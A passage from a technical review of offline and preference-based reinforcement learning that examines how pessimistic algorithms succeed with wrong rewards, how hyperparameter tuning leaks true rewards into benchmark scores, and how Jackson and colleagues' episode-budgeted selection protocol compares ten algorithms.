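If $P$ is 200, leaving after 5 steps is worth −195.1 and leaving after 200 steps is worth −113.4, so staying is better even though each step loses a point. If $P$ is only 50, the values are −52.5 and −93.3, and the best policy leaves as soon as it can. The pessimism therefore has to be strong enough to make staying the better choice.

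The second part concerns how people collect data. Hopper's recordings end when the robot falls, so most of the long ones show a robot that hops well. Li and colleagues found that return was almost proportional to episode length on the medium dataset. A policy can stay within this data for 1,000 steps only if it does not fall, and not falling earns most of the reward.

Their grid world combines the two parts. An agent should reach a key, worth +1, and avoid lava, worth −1. Recordings stopped early if the agent touched lava and otherwise ran until the end of the episode. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. Behaviour cloning copied the mixture of good and bad routes and failed. PEVI, a pessimistic tabular algorithm, learned the same successful policy from each of the three wrong rewards. It starts from very low values and subtracts a penalty that is larger for actions with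 fewer examples in the recordings. It therefore treats a recording that stopped early as having the worst possible outcome, which makes the route to the key look best.

### What the theorem assumes

Li and colleagues also prove a general version of this argument. They assume that the data include every state and action an optimal policy would visit, that the possibly wrong rewards lie between −1 and 1, and that the algorithm is sufficiently pessimistic. They also assume a technical condition that rules out cases where a tiny chance of leaving the data would allow a large gain in the wrong reward.

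The theorem's central assumption is positive data bias, which means that any policy that does nearly as well as possible on the wrong reward while almost never leaving the data is also nearly optimal for the true reward. Under this assumption, with high probability, the learned policy comes close to the best possible true return and rarely leaves the data. More data and stronger pessimism shrink the gap, down to a limit that depends on the strength of the bias.

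Assuming positive data bias comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it means that the policies which satisfy the constraint are good. The theorem adds that a pessimistic algorithm enforces the constraint without anyone writing it into the code. Whether a particular dataset has the bias has to be tested. The proofs cover several algorithms, including ATAC, PSPI and MOPO, but not IQL, CQL or the decision transformer. They also don't account for how hard it is in practice to find a policy that stays in the data.

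The table fits this account fairly well. HalfCheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs, so their length gives no information about performance. On its medium-expert dataset, a policy can stay in the data by imitating either the mediocre runs or the expert ones, and wrong rewards cut ATAC's score by half or more. Hopper's medium-replay dataset contains many different behaviours, and wrong rewards again lower the score a lot, although it remains well above that of behaviour cloning. The expert datasets are biased differently, because a policy that stays in the data there has to act like the expert.

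In the Meta-World benchmark, a robot arm performs tasks such as pushing an object or inserting a peg. Li and colleagues recorded 110 attempts at each of 15 tasks, 10 from a hand-written controller and 100 from the same controller with noise added to its actions. They then tested the policies on new goals. On peg insertion, behaviour cloning succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true rewards and between 83% and 92% with the wrong ones. On the reaching task, behaviour cloning succeeded 59% of the time, while ATAC reached 86% with the true rewards and at least 81% with each wrong one. On the drawer-opening task, however, ATAC's success rate fell from 72% with the true rewards to 35% with zero rewards, while behaviour cloning succeeded 88% of the time.

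### What the researchers supplied besides the rewards

Li and colleagues partly introduced the bias in Meta-World themselves. They ended each recording when the arm succeeded and marked success as a final state, which a pessimistic algorithm treats as staying in the data forever. They say the original environment, where every episode lasts 500 steps, generally lacks this bias.

For Hopper and Walker2d they did the opposite, deleting the steps on which the robot fell before training with wrong rewards, because otherwise falling would count as a way of staying in the data. So in both benchmarks, someone who knew the task decided which endings were good. In hospital records, a stay can end because the patient recovered or died. If an algorithm treated both endings as leaving the data, the policy that stayed in the data longest would be one that kept patients in hospital.

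With the true rewards, deleting the falls made little difference to ATAC but had a large effect on CQL. On Walker2d's medium dataset, CQL scored 81.4 with the true rewards, 2.1 with the true rewards and the falls deleted, and 2.0 with zero rewards. The deletion alone can account for the drop to 2.0, so that drop can't be used to judge whether CQL needs the rewards or how it uses them.

The true rewards also influenced the results through tuning. For every algorithm except the decision transformer, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of its pessimism for each dataset and kind of reward, and chose the one with the best true score in the simulator. Even a policy trained on negated rewards therefore benefited from the test environment, although its final score came from new seeds. The tuning scores could also be very noisy. With random rewards on Hopper's medium-expert data, PSPI averaged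 101.1 on the two tuning seeds and 58.8 on the ten new ones.

Tuning may also explain a disagreement between the two studies. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay dataset, CQL with zero rewards had a normalised score of about −2 in Shin and colleagues' tests and 34.2 in Li and colleagues' tests. In their 2023 search, Li and colleagues chose a pessimism coefficient of 0.1 for the true rewards and 100 for every wrong reward. The higher coefficient pushes CQL much closer to imitation. Shin and colleagues list a single group of CQL settings, with a coefficient of 5. The studies' code and data may also have differed in other ways, but a test of whether an algorithm needs rewards can depend on who chose its hyperparameters and how.

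### What a high score can show

A high benchmark score does not necessarily show that an algorithm used the reward. On Hopper's medium dataset, for example, a new algorithm could beat an old one simply because it stays closer to the recorded data. Tuning the strength of its pessimism in the simulator could then select the value that best exploits how the recordings ended. The new algorithm might keep Hopper upright very well but have no advantage on a task where all recordings have the same length.

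The problem is especially serious for PbRL, where the learned reward is what is being tested. Shin and colleagues trained policies on rewards inferred from comparisons. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay dataset, these policies scored between 94.0 and 100.0, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and training on the true rewards scores 100. Training on the average reward scored 95.4. On maze2d-medium, the best learned reward scored 86.4, while both constant rewards did worse than a random policy. The 86.4 is therefore much better evidence that the method learned something about the task than the higher HalfCheetah scores are.

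Li and colleagues propose training every algorithm on wrong rewards as well as true ones. They summarise the results for a dataset as

$$\text{estimated positive bias} = \frac{\hat J^\star}{\max\big(\hat J^\star - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\ 0\big)},$$

where $\hat J^\star$ is an estimate of the best possible return and the other terms are the true returns of policies trained on the wrong rewards. With 100 as the best possible score, ATAC's results give 100/8.5, or about 11.8, for Hopper's medium dataset. If even the worst of the three policies reaches the best possible score, the estimate is infinite.

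This number doesn't measure how much the true rewards help. HalfCheetah's medium and medium-expert datasets both get 1.7, but the true rewards beat the best wrong reward by 8.1 points on medium and by 45.1 on medium-expert, which makes medium-expert a far better test of learning from rewards. Reporting the true-reward and wrong-reward scores side by side avoids this problem. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, report scores for true and zero rewards on every offline task they use. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses all three wrong rewards to check whether its new datasets are suitable.

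Running the control with all three wrong rewards quadruples the number of training runs, and scoring the policies still requires a simulator. A good score with wrong rewards also does not prove that an algorithm ignores the true rewards when it has them. ATAC scored well with every reward on Hopper's medium dataset, but it clearly used the true rewards on HalfCheetah's medium-expert dataset. The control identifies datasets on which a good score does not show whether the algorithm used the true rewards.

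### The same effect as robustness

The effect may be welcome to someone who wants a good policy and does not care how it was produced. Li and colleagues describe offline RL as "doubly robust" because it can work if either the rewards are correct or the data have a positive bias. This could help where good rewards are hard to write down. The effect also suggests that more varied data, which researchers usually want, can do harm when the rewards are unreliable, because they give a policy more ways to do the wrong thing while staying within the logged data.

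They also argue that a pessimistic algorithm should be safe if its data contain only safe states and a safe policy can stay within those states. To test this, they took 16 simulated navigation tasks, deleted every step that incurred a safety cost, and ran ATAC on the rest. It stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks. The best specialised safe-RL method for each task, which was given the full data and the cost limits, stayed within the limit on seven. That is a good result for such a simple procedure, though it comes from three seeds. On the four tasks that involved moving in circles, ATAC's costs were roughly three to six times the limit, so filtering the data did not guarantee safety.

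The bias in a dataset can also be a disadvantage. Li and colleagues warn that offline RL may preserve social biases in its data and that relabelling the rewards will not easily correct them. If a hospital's physicians had always undertreated pain in one group of patients, penalising undertreatment in the reward function might change little, because the records would contain no examples of better treatment.

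## 2023 to 2026: comparing methods that learn from preferences

Offline RL needs a reward for every step in the log, and some goals are hard to express that way. A hospital that cannot agree on how to weigh pain, side effects and length of stay could instead ask its physicians which of two recorded treatments they prefer. Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) learns from such comparisons. Researchers test these methods on simulated tasks with a known true reward, which they need to score the results. Tuning hyperparameters against those scores therefore uses the true reward as well as the environment.

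### From comparisons to a policy

In the usual pipeline, an annotator looks at pairs of short segments from the log, typically 25 to 200 steps long, and says which is better or that they are equally good. A network $r_\theta(s,a)$ then learns rewards that explain the answers. The standard link between rewards and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability that the annotator prefers segment $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$ depend on their total rewards:

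$$P_\theta(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{\exp R_\theta(\sigma_1)}{\exp R_\theta(\sigma_1) + \exp R_\theta(\sigma_2)}, \qquad R_\theta(\sigma) = \sum_{(s,a)\in\sigma} r_\theta(s,a).$$

If the totals are 12 and 10, the model predicts that the annotator will prefer the first segment with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 88%. Training adjusts $\theta$ to maximize the probability of the recorded answers. The network then assigns a reward to every step of the much larger log, and an offline algorithm, most often IQL, trains a policy on the labeled log.

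Three methods from 2023 appear repeatedly in later comparisons. Preference Transformer replaces the plain reward network, which scores each step separately, with a transformer that also takes earlier steps as input and gives some steps more weight. Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) expresses the reward through the value function instead of using a separate reward network. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) trains the policy directly on preference data, much as direct preference optimisation does for language models.

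### Why a test score leaks twice

In ordinary offline RL, a test score leaks only how a policy behaves in the environment, because the logged data already contains the rewards. In preference-based RL (PbRL), the true rewards are supposed to be unknown. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem as learning from comparisons and unlabelled recordings, without the true reward. But a normalised score is a rescaled sum of true rewards, and a success rate comes from a program that checks whether the robot completed the task. A researcher who tries 20 settings of the reward network and keeps the one with the highest score has used the true reward to choose between learned rewards.

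A test score leaks information about both what a policy would do and the true reward for doing it, but each leak can also occur separately. A hospital with a perfect simulator of its patients could see what each policy would do, but its physicians would still have to judge the outcomes, and those judgements should count towards the labelling budget. Someone with the true reward but no simulator could compare it with several learned rewards on the logged data and keep the closest.

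Tuning adds little information when measured in bits. Choosing one of 20 configurations conveys at most $\log_2 20$, or 4.3 bits, which is less than five error-free yes-or-no answers can convey, and studies often use 100 to 1,000 comparisons. But the information from tuning is directly about what the final score measures, while many of the comparisons may concern behaviour that a good policy would never show. A study that tunes separately for each dataset also gets new information of this kind for each one.

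True rewards can even affect a trained policy while it is running. A decision transformer normally subtracts each reward it receives from its target return as the episode proceeds. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) used such a policy in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, but they recognised that these rewards would not be available and subtracted a fixed amount at every step instead.

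### Rewards that comparisons cannot tell apart

Comparisons of equally long segments cannot determine the overall level of the reward. Suppose a learned reward averages −0.2 per step on Hopper. Adding 0.5 to every step raises the totals of two 100-step segments by 50 each, so the Bradley-Terry probability does not change. But because the episode ends when the robot falls, the added 0.5 changes whether falling early or continuing to hop gives the higher return. Without discounting, falling after 100 steps returns −20 under the original reward, and hopping for 1,000 steps returns −200. With 0.5 added, the returns are 30 and 300. Pessimism can counteract the incentive to fall, as it did with negated rewards, but only if it is strong enough.

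Gao and colleagues encountered this problem on some running-robot tasks, where they found that performance "severely deteriorates" unless the reward network's last layer prevents negative outputs. They suspected that negative rewards encouraged the policy to end episodes early. They therefore added such a layer to every method with a reward network for Hopper and Walker2d, and left it out for tasks where episodes do not end early.

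This fix was reasonable, and they acknowledge that it builds in an assumption that may not match the true reward. But they learned from the policies' scores that they needed it. The assumption also suits only tasks where a longer episode is better, which is not true of hospital stays.

Others rescale the rewards after training the network. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces LiRE, maps the lowest learned reward in a dataset to 0 and the highest to 1. Tu and colleagues train three reward networks, normalise each one's outputs, and then average them. Across nine running-robot datasets, their method averaged 82.9 points with normalisation and 80.3 without it, but normalising the true rewards significantly reduced performance. Rescaling that helps with a flawed learned reward can therefore do harm with an accurate one, and a user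 who has only comparisons does not know how flawed the learned reward is.

### Published and rerun scores

Because such details matter, Gao and colleagues listed the published scores of three earlier methods beside those from their own implementations. They used IQL to train the policies for the plain network and Preference Transformer. The annotators were human, and the reruns used five seeds:

| Dataset | Plain network, published | Rerun | Preference Transformer, published | Rerun | IPL, published | Rerun |
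|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 11.6 | 64.3 | 84.5 | 77.4 | 73.6 | 56.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 57.8 | 86.3 | 69.0 | 78.7 | 74.5 | 67.8 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 72.1 | 69.5 | 71.3 | 64.0 | 59.9 | 42.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 108.3 | 90.8 | 110.1 | 102.2 | 108.5 | 106.1 |
| Average | 62.4 | 77.7 | 83.7 | 80.6 | 79.1 | 68.1 |

The largest gap is 52.7 points, for the plain network on Hopper's medium-replay dataset. On average, the published scores put Preference Transformer 21 points ahead of the plain network and IPL 17 points ahead. In the reruns, Preference Transformer is only 3 points ahead of the plain network, and IPL is almost 10 points behind it. Standard deviations in the reruns were as high as 27.8, so a 3-point lead is weak evidence that Preference Transformer is better.

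The choice of baseline scores also changes how good the new method looks. Hindsight Preference Learning, which judges each action partly by what followed it in the recording, averaged 90.0 on these datasets. That is 27.6 points above the published scores for the plain network but only 12.3 above the rerun scores. The smaller lead is some evidence that the new method's designers did not neglect this baseline. They kept IPL's original hyperparameters, so IPL's lower scores may come from the code, the seeds, or settings that did not suit the new code.

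Differences between papers can be larger still. On the robot hand's pen task with human demonstrations, Gao and colleagues report 14.1 for a plain reward network followed by IQL and 11.2 for Preference Transformer. Tu and colleagues report 99.8 for learned rewards followed by IQL on a dataset of the same name. The two papers used comparisons from different annotators, but this probably does not explain the whole gap, because Gao and colleagues' policy scored only 78.5 even when trained on the true rewards. Anyone who copied a baseline from the first paper could report a very large improvement that would disappear in a comparison with the second paper's baseline.

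### Datasets that need the reward

The running-robot comparisons have another weakness, because pessimistic algorithms can do well on some of these datasets even when the rewards are meaningless. The LiRE team therefore built 14 datasets, 11 from Meta-World and three from the DeepMind Control Suite. For most of them, the team trained an agent online until it succeeded about half the time and kept all the experience it had collected. The other datasets mix expert runs, runs from the wrong task and random behaviour.

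They then trained IQL on each dataset with true, zero, random and negated rewards. On every dataset, training with wrong rewards scored less than a third as high as training with the true ones. In the Control Suite's walking task, for example, the return was 839.6 with true rewards, 189.6 with zero rewards, 234.1 with random ones and 28.8 with negated ones. These datasets are a much stricter test than most D4RL datasets, but the team checked this only with IQL, and another algorithm might learn more from the same wrong rewards.

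The table shows success rates in percent for the eight main Meta-World tasks. The four right-hand columns are for policies that learned from 500 comparisons, which a script answered using the true rewards:

| Task | True | Zero | Random | Negated | Plain network | Preference Transformer | IPL | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | 88.3 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 22.9 | 34.7 | 67.2 |
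| Press button behind wall | 56.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.9 | 79.1 |
| Close box | 93.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 51.5 |
| Turn dial | 75.4 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 2.4 | 50.2 | 68.7 | 31.5 | 79.1 |
| Sweep | 98.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 79.8 | 43.1 | 27.2 | 77.5 |
| Sweep into hole | 78.8 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 0.1 | 24.8 | 20.5 | 32.2 | 49.1 |
| Open drawer | 100.0 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 | 98.1 | 88.7 | 19.0 | 99.4 |
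| Pull lever | 98.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 50.5 | 82.4 | 31.2 | 95.7 |
| Average | 86.1 | 10.3 | 9.4 | 0.3 | 40.4 | 40.9 | 23.8 | 74.8 |

The plain network and Preference Transformer each did no better than having no reward on three of the eight tasks. Readers could not see this without the zero-reward column. With 1,000 comparisons, the plain network's average rose only to 43.8 and Preference Transformer's fell to about 39.

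LiRE does better for two reasons. First, it uses ordinary comparisons to insert each new segment into a ranked list by binary search. The list implies the answers to many comparisons that nobody made, giving about 11 pairs for every answer collected. Second, LiRE replaces $\exp R_\theta(\sigma)$ in the Bradley-Terry formula with a positive $R_\theta(\sigma)$, which tends to spread out the rewards of the best segments.

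How much each change contributes depends on a training setting. The main results use reward networks trained for 300 passes over the comparisons, but the LiRE team also tried 5,000. The average success rates on the eight tasks were:

| Version | 300 passes | 5,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, separate pairs | 40.4 | 56.7 |
| Ranked lists, exponential formula | 45.9 | 74.6 |
| Ranked lists, linear formula (LiRE) | 74.8 | 81.0 |

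Longer training alone adds 16 points to the plain network's score. With 300 passes, the linear formula adds 29 points to the score with ranked lists, and the lists seem almost unimportant. With 5,000 passes, the lists add 18 points and the linear formula adds 6. Two of the eight results behind the 81.0 are identical, including their standard deviations, so one may be a copying error. LiRE stays well ahead, but a reader of the main results alone would overestimate its lead and the importance of the formula.

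The older methods may also have performed worse for lack of tuning. The team ran IPL with the settings its designers had used on other datasets. The results fairly represent what a user without a simulator would get, but they do not show how well IPL could do with tuning.

### Rerunning Contrastive Preference Learning

Before comparing methods in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) checked whether they could reproduce CPL. They ran its official code unchanged on its original Meta-World data, with four seeds. On most of the six tasks, the success rates were close to the published ones. They identify one exception, sliding a plate, where the rate fell from 61.1% to 45.3% on one dataset and from 56.4% to 41.1% on the other. The rate for picking objects from a bin also fell on one dataset, from 83.2% to 69.1%, but with a standard deviation of 21.4 this could easily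 be chance.

These modest differences are enough to reverse a comparison. Averaged over the six tasks, the new method (PPL) scored 65.0% and 63.1% on the two datasets. CPL's published averages are 66.6% and 67.9%, but when PPL's designers reran its code, they got 64.0% and 61.9%. PPL therefore seems slightly worse than CPL when compared with the published scores, but slightly better when compared with the rerun. These results suggest that the two methods are about equal on this data.

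PPL's clear advantage over CPL appears on four datasets that Cho and colleagues made themselves, where PPL averaged between 57% and 72% and CPL between 34% and 51%. CPL did worse on all four than simple imitation of the preferred segments. PPL uses information about which policy produced each recording, so it should do well when recordings come from policies of different quality. But CPL did badly even on the two datasets that came from a single policy.

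Some of that drop may come from how Cho and colleagues prepared the data. They kept the full recordings, while CPL's code cuts off each recording soon after the robot succeeds so that successful steps do not dominate the segments. They also skipped a step that improves the value function used to produce the scripted answers, and note that this may have made their labels noisier. On the bin-picking task, CPL's success rate was 76.0% on its own densely labelled data and 22.7% on the closest new dataset.

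The training settings may have differed too. Dropout randomly switches off a share of a network during training. The paper lists a dropout rate of 0.25 for reproducing CPL and 0 otherwise, although according to its text only the dataset changed. To choose between the methods, a user would need to know which of these differences mattered.

### Plain and transformer reward models on human labels

Tu and colleagues trained the plain reward network and Preference Transformer on crowdsourced human comparisons. On the medium-replay datasets for the running robots, policies trained on the transformer's rewards did worse, and their scores fluctuated more during training.

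They looked for the cause in a Hopper recording of 712 steps. The plain network's reward followed the robot's jumps, landings and final fall. The transformer's reward barely responded to them, and for the first 600 steps it repeated a pattern every 200 steps. The annotators had judged 200-step segments, so the transformer was trained on nothing longer, and the team had to cut long recordings into pieces before labelling them. The transformer's poor result may therefore reflect the difference in length between its training segments and the full recordings more than a weakness of transformers.

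The other comparisons also give little reason to prefer Preference Transformer. It led the plain network by 3 points in Gao and colleagues' reruns and by half a point on LiRE's eight tasks. All these tests come from papers that propose a competing method, so the researchers had no particular reason to get the best possible results from Preference Transformer. They had no reason to favour the plain network either, which makes the near-tie more credible.

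### How the studies chose their settings

| Study | Seeds | Score reported | Choice of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 5 | average of ten episodes per seed | mostly one list for each group of tasks |
| LiRE | 6 | average of the last five evaluations | IQL settings from the CORL library, no stated procedure for its own |
| Cho and colleagues | 4 | highest average during training | one list for all offline tasks |
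| Tu and colleagues | 5 | last checkpoint | two settings adjusted for each environment |

None of these studies describes choosing its settings without the test environment. Cho and colleagues also report the highest point of each averaged training curve, so the test scores determine when training stops. LiRE's designers do not seem to have tuned every setting to the test scores, since their default of 100 comparisons per ranked list did worse than a single list of 500 on both tasks where they tested it.

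Tu and colleagues write that two settings of their method, DTR, need adjusting in different environments "to achieve the best performance". One is a weight that works much like the one in TD3+BC. Its chosen values range from 0.001 for one door-opening dataset to 3 for one Hopper dataset. Most of the baseline scores in the main table come from earlier papers, so those baselines did not receive the same adjustment.

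DTR averaged 82.9 on nine D4RL datasets, 5.5 points above the best baseline with copied scores. Almost three fifths of this lead comes from Hopper's medium dataset, where DTR scored 90.7 and that baseline scored 61.9. Li and colleagues trained ATAC on the same dataset with every reward set to zero, and it scored 94.0, so DTR's 29-point gain may be real but is weak evidence that it makes better use of human preferences.

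Newer studies have not settled on a common set of tasks that would avoid this problem. Tu and colleagues used D4RL, while Cho and colleagues used Meta-World with both CPL's datasets and their own. A zero-reward control like Zhou and Biyik's would let readers judge a dataset whatever its origin.

### What the comparisons themselves can check

PbRL has one advantage over ordinary offline RL for tuning. A researcher can hold back some of the comparisons and test how well the reward network predicts their answers, as in supervised learning. This test uses neither the simulator nor the true reward, and could help choose settings such as the number of training passes. Tu and colleagues used a weaker version, stopping training once the network correctly predicted 96.8% of the answers it was trained on. Gao and colleagues selected Preference Transformer's reward model without validation.

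Correct predictions do not guarantee a useful reward, though. Gao and colleagues built a small gambling task in which a risky action leads to a good outcome 10% of the time and a bad one otherwise, while a safe action always leads to a neutral outcome. The safe action is better on average, but most of the risky gambles in the comparisons happened to end well. Gao and colleagues trained plain reward networks with 500 different seeds. Every network predicted all the answers correctly, yet almost half gave the risky action a higher reward than the safe one. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the total reward for each segment, so it can assign to the risky action some of the reward that belongs to the lucky outcome.

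Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, deal with such errors by being pessimistic about the reward as well. For each policy $\pi$, their method looks for a reward that makes it look bad compared with the policy $\mu$ that produced the log:

$$\min_r\ \big[V_r(\pi) - V_r(\mu) + \lambda\, \mathcal{E}(r, \hat r)\big].$$

Here $V_r$ is the expected return under reward $r$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures how far $r$ departs from the learned reward $\hat r$ when ranking logged recordings. The method then optimises the policy to perform well even under this unfavourable reward. If $\lambda$ is very large, the method relies almost completely on the learned reward, including its mistakes. If $\lambda$ is very small, almost any departure from the logged behaviour looks risky, and the safest policy is to imitate the log. A hospital would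 therefore have to decide how far to trust its physicians' comparisons as well as its records.

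## 2025 and 2026: counting every test episode spent on tuning

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov measured a user's budget by the number of policies tested, while Jackson and colleagues count single episodes, each of which gives only a noisy score. Jackson and colleagues' protocol simulates a user who has trained several policies, has a fixed number of test episodes, and must choose which policy to run next after each episode. In their slides, they call offline RL "chronically online", and they want papers to state how much testing a result depends on.

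### Four settings and a stricter definition of a method

Jackson and colleagues distinguish four settings by how a policy may interact with the environment before and after deployment, which is when people start relying on the policy.

| Setting | Trained from the log | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot offline RL | one policy | no interaction | no change |
| Selection before deployment | several policies | a limited number of test episodes to pick one | no change |
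| Selection after deployment | several policies | no interaction | switching between the policies according to their results |
| Offline-to-online RL | one policy | limited interaction | further training on new data |

In the zero-shot setting, a hospital would train one policy and use it on every patient. In the next setting, it would first run a small trial of several policies. It could also start with one policy and switch if the results are poor, or keep training a policy on new patients.

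Jackson and colleagues say that most offline RL papers implicitly fall under selection before deployment, because they report scores after tuning in the environment. These papers usually assume enough episodes to measure every policy precisely.

Jackson and colleagues define a method as an algorithm plus a range for each hyperparameter, fixed across datasets, so researchers can choose those ranges well or badly. A wide range is more likely to contain an excellent configuration, but a user with few episodes for tuning will waste them on bad configurations. Narrowing the range is safer for that user but limits what someone with more episodes can achieve.

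For TD3+BC, the protocol lists a range of 1 to 4 for the weight $\alpha$. This range includes the default of 2.5 but excludes the values of 10 or more that Tarasov and colleagues had found best on nine of the 12 running-robot datasets compared earlier. The protocol thus evaluates TD3+BC roughly as its designers published it, and a version with a wider range would count as a different method.

For ReBRAC, the range covers only the two penalties. The other settings are fixed, including a batch size of 1,024 and a discount factor of 0.99. Tarasov and colleagues had used smaller batches and a discount factor of 0.999 in the mazes, and undoing either choice lowered ReBRAC's score there by more than 30 points. If the fixed settings also applied to the maze runs in the new comparison, they put ReBRAC at a large disadvantage. That may be unfair, but somebody with a new problem would not know which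 domain's settings to copy. Researchers could include both discount factors in the range, but users would then have to use test episodes to find the right one.

### Spending one episode at a time

For each algorithm and dataset, Jackson and colleagues draw 20 random hyperparameter configurations from the algorithm's range and train one policy with each, using a random seed. They run every policy in the simulator for many episodes and store the return of each episode. They can then imitate a test episode by drawing one of the stored returns, without using the policies or the simulator again.

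Jackson and colleagues then simulate a user's search. They draw eight of the 20 policies and use a bandit algorithm to choose which one to run in each episode, without knowing in advance which performs best. After every episode, they take the policy with the best average return so far and record its true average, which they know from the stored returns. They repeat the search 500 times, drawing eight new policies each time, and plot the average result against the number of episodes.

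The default bandit uses an upper confidence bound (UCB). It runs every policy once and from then on runs whichever has the highest optimistic estimate. In the classical form of the rule, as *Do we even need UCB*, a notebook of bandit experiments, presents it, the estimate for policy $k$ is

$$\hat\mu_k + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_k}}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_k$ is the policy's average return so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, $n_k$ is the number of episodes it has run, and $t$ is the total number of episodes. The square root is large for a policy with few episodes, so the bandit returns to it even if its average is low.

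Suppose there are three policies whose true averages are 70, 60 and 40. A is steady, B is erratic and C is poor. A search might begin like this (the returns are invented):

| Episode | Policy run | Return | Average of A | Average of B | Average of C | Current choice | True average of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 68 | 68 | – | – | A | 70 |
| 2 | B | 95 | 68 | 95 | – | B | 60 |
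| 3 | C | 41 | 68 | 95 | 41 | B | 60 |
| 4 | B | 40 | 68 | 67.5 | 41 | A | 70 |
| 5 | A | 72 | 70 | 67.5 | 41 | A | 70 |
| 6 | C | 39 | 70 | 67.5 | 40 | A | 70 |

Before the fourth episode, each policy has run once, so the square root is $\sqrt{2\ln 3}$, or 1.48, for all three. B has the highest estimate, 0.95 + 1.48 = 2.43, so the bandit runs it again. B's second return is poor, which makes A the current choice. Before the fifth episode, the square root is 1.67 for A and C but only 1.18 for B, and the estimates are 2.35 for A, 1.85 for B and 2.08 for C. The bandit therefore runs A, and then C, which has had only one episode.

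The last column shows what the protocol reports. After the second episode, the simulated user has seen a return of 95 from B, but the protocol records 60. A lucky episode can therefore mislead the user without inflating the published score. In the earlier invented example with 20 configurations, the published score would be 76.7 instead of 80.9. The access effect remains, but readers can see how it grows with the number of episodes.

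Luck with the training seed counts differently because each candidate is a single trained network, and the user deploys the one that did well in the tests. A network that is good because of a lucky seed stays good after deployment. The curve therefore applies to someone who keeps the tested policy, but not to a hospital that tunes once and retrains every year.

### Ten algorithms on nine datasets

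Jackson and colleagues compared ten algorithms on nine D4RL datasets. Three come from the running robots, three from the robot hand's pen task, and one each from the kitchen, a ball in a maze and the four-legged robot in a maze. They chose datasets on which current algorithms don't fail or succeed completely.

No algorithm did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC ranked first at some number of episodes on five datasets and IQL on four. This standard is lenient because an algorithm only has to lead at one point on the curve. Both did worse than other algorithms on the remaining datasets, but Jackson and colleagues still consider ReBRAC and IQL the clearest baselines for new work.

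Three of the ten, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, train a policy inside a learned model of the environment. On the six datasets that don't involve running robots, none of them ranked higher than sixth or beat behaviour cloning at any number of episodes. The original evaluations of all three used only simulated locomotion. Jackson and colleagues see this as a sign that the methods, or at least their hyperparameters, are overfitted to those tasks.

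Part of the failure may have a cause other than overfitting. Jackson and colleagues wrote new code for every algorithm and checked it on the running robots with five seeds. They say the scores match those of earlier implementations, but some are strangely low. COMBO scored 3.1 on Hopper's medium dataset, where behaviour cloning scored 55.7, and CQL scored 1.4 on the expert dataset, where behaviour cloning scored 109.5. If an algorithm can fail this badly on tasks it was made for, its failure on the kitchen tasks is weaker evidence of overfitting.

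### Policies that look best after one episode

Some of the curves dip, even though more testing should help a user choose. Jackson and colleagues traced one dip to a group of ReBRAC policies trained on Hopper's medium dataset, which they call distractor policies. Their average returns were lower than those of the better policies, but their best episodes scored higher. In 100,000 simulated searches, the chance that the user preferred a distractor rose while the bandit was running each policy for the first time.

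An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that four of eight policies are steady and always score 72. The other four are erratic, scoring 100 in a fifth of their episodes and 40 in the rest, so they average 52. The user runs each policy once, in random order, and always prefers the one with the highest return so far. After one episode, the preferred policy has an expected true average of 62.0. After three, this rises to 65.8, because the user has probably found a steady policy. After eight, it falls to 60.2, because there is a 59% chance that at least one erratic policy has scored 100.

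Each added policy creates another chance of a misleading success without making the existing estimates more accurate. If the user ran 16 policies, in the same proportions, for one episode each, the selected policy would have an expected true average of 55.4. Using the same 16 episodes to run eight policies twice would raise that expected average to 69.0, because an erratic policy would need two lucky episodes to win.

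Jackson and colleagues found the same pattern in their stored returns, where the dip deepened as they gave the bandit more policies. They recommend limiting the number of candidates to suit the available episodes. Expected online performance cannot reveal this problem, because the expected best of several exactly measured scores never falls as more are added. The finding that a longer list of candidates can lead to a worse choice may be the paper's most useful result for a hospital that can treat only a few patients with each policy.

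### Unifloral and two new algorithms

Training 20 configurations of each of ten algorithms on each of nine datasets, as the protocol requires, produces 1,800 policies. Jackson and colleagues reduced the training time with a code library, Unifloral, which trains CQL for a million steps in 9.8 minutes on one GPU, compared with 180.3 minutes for the CORL library. Training 20 CQL policies then takes a little over three hours instead of 60.

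Unifloral also contains a single program, also called Unifloral, that can act as most of the other algorithms. For example, the choice between imitating every logged action and giving more weight to the good ones becomes a setting, like the learning rate. Jackson and colleagues left CQL out of this program because they think its performance does not justify its complexity.

They used the program to build TD3-AWR, which replaces ReBRAC's plain imitation term with IQL's weighted one. TD3-AWR's curve stayed above ReBRAC's on six of the nine datasets and below it on one. It stayed above IQL's on seven. On some datasets TD3-AWR beat ReBRAC even with few episodes, although it has more hyperparameters to search. They also built MoBRAC, which trains a policy with ReBRAC inside a model learned as in MOPO. MoBRAC did better than the other model-based methods on six datasets and tied with MOPO on three.

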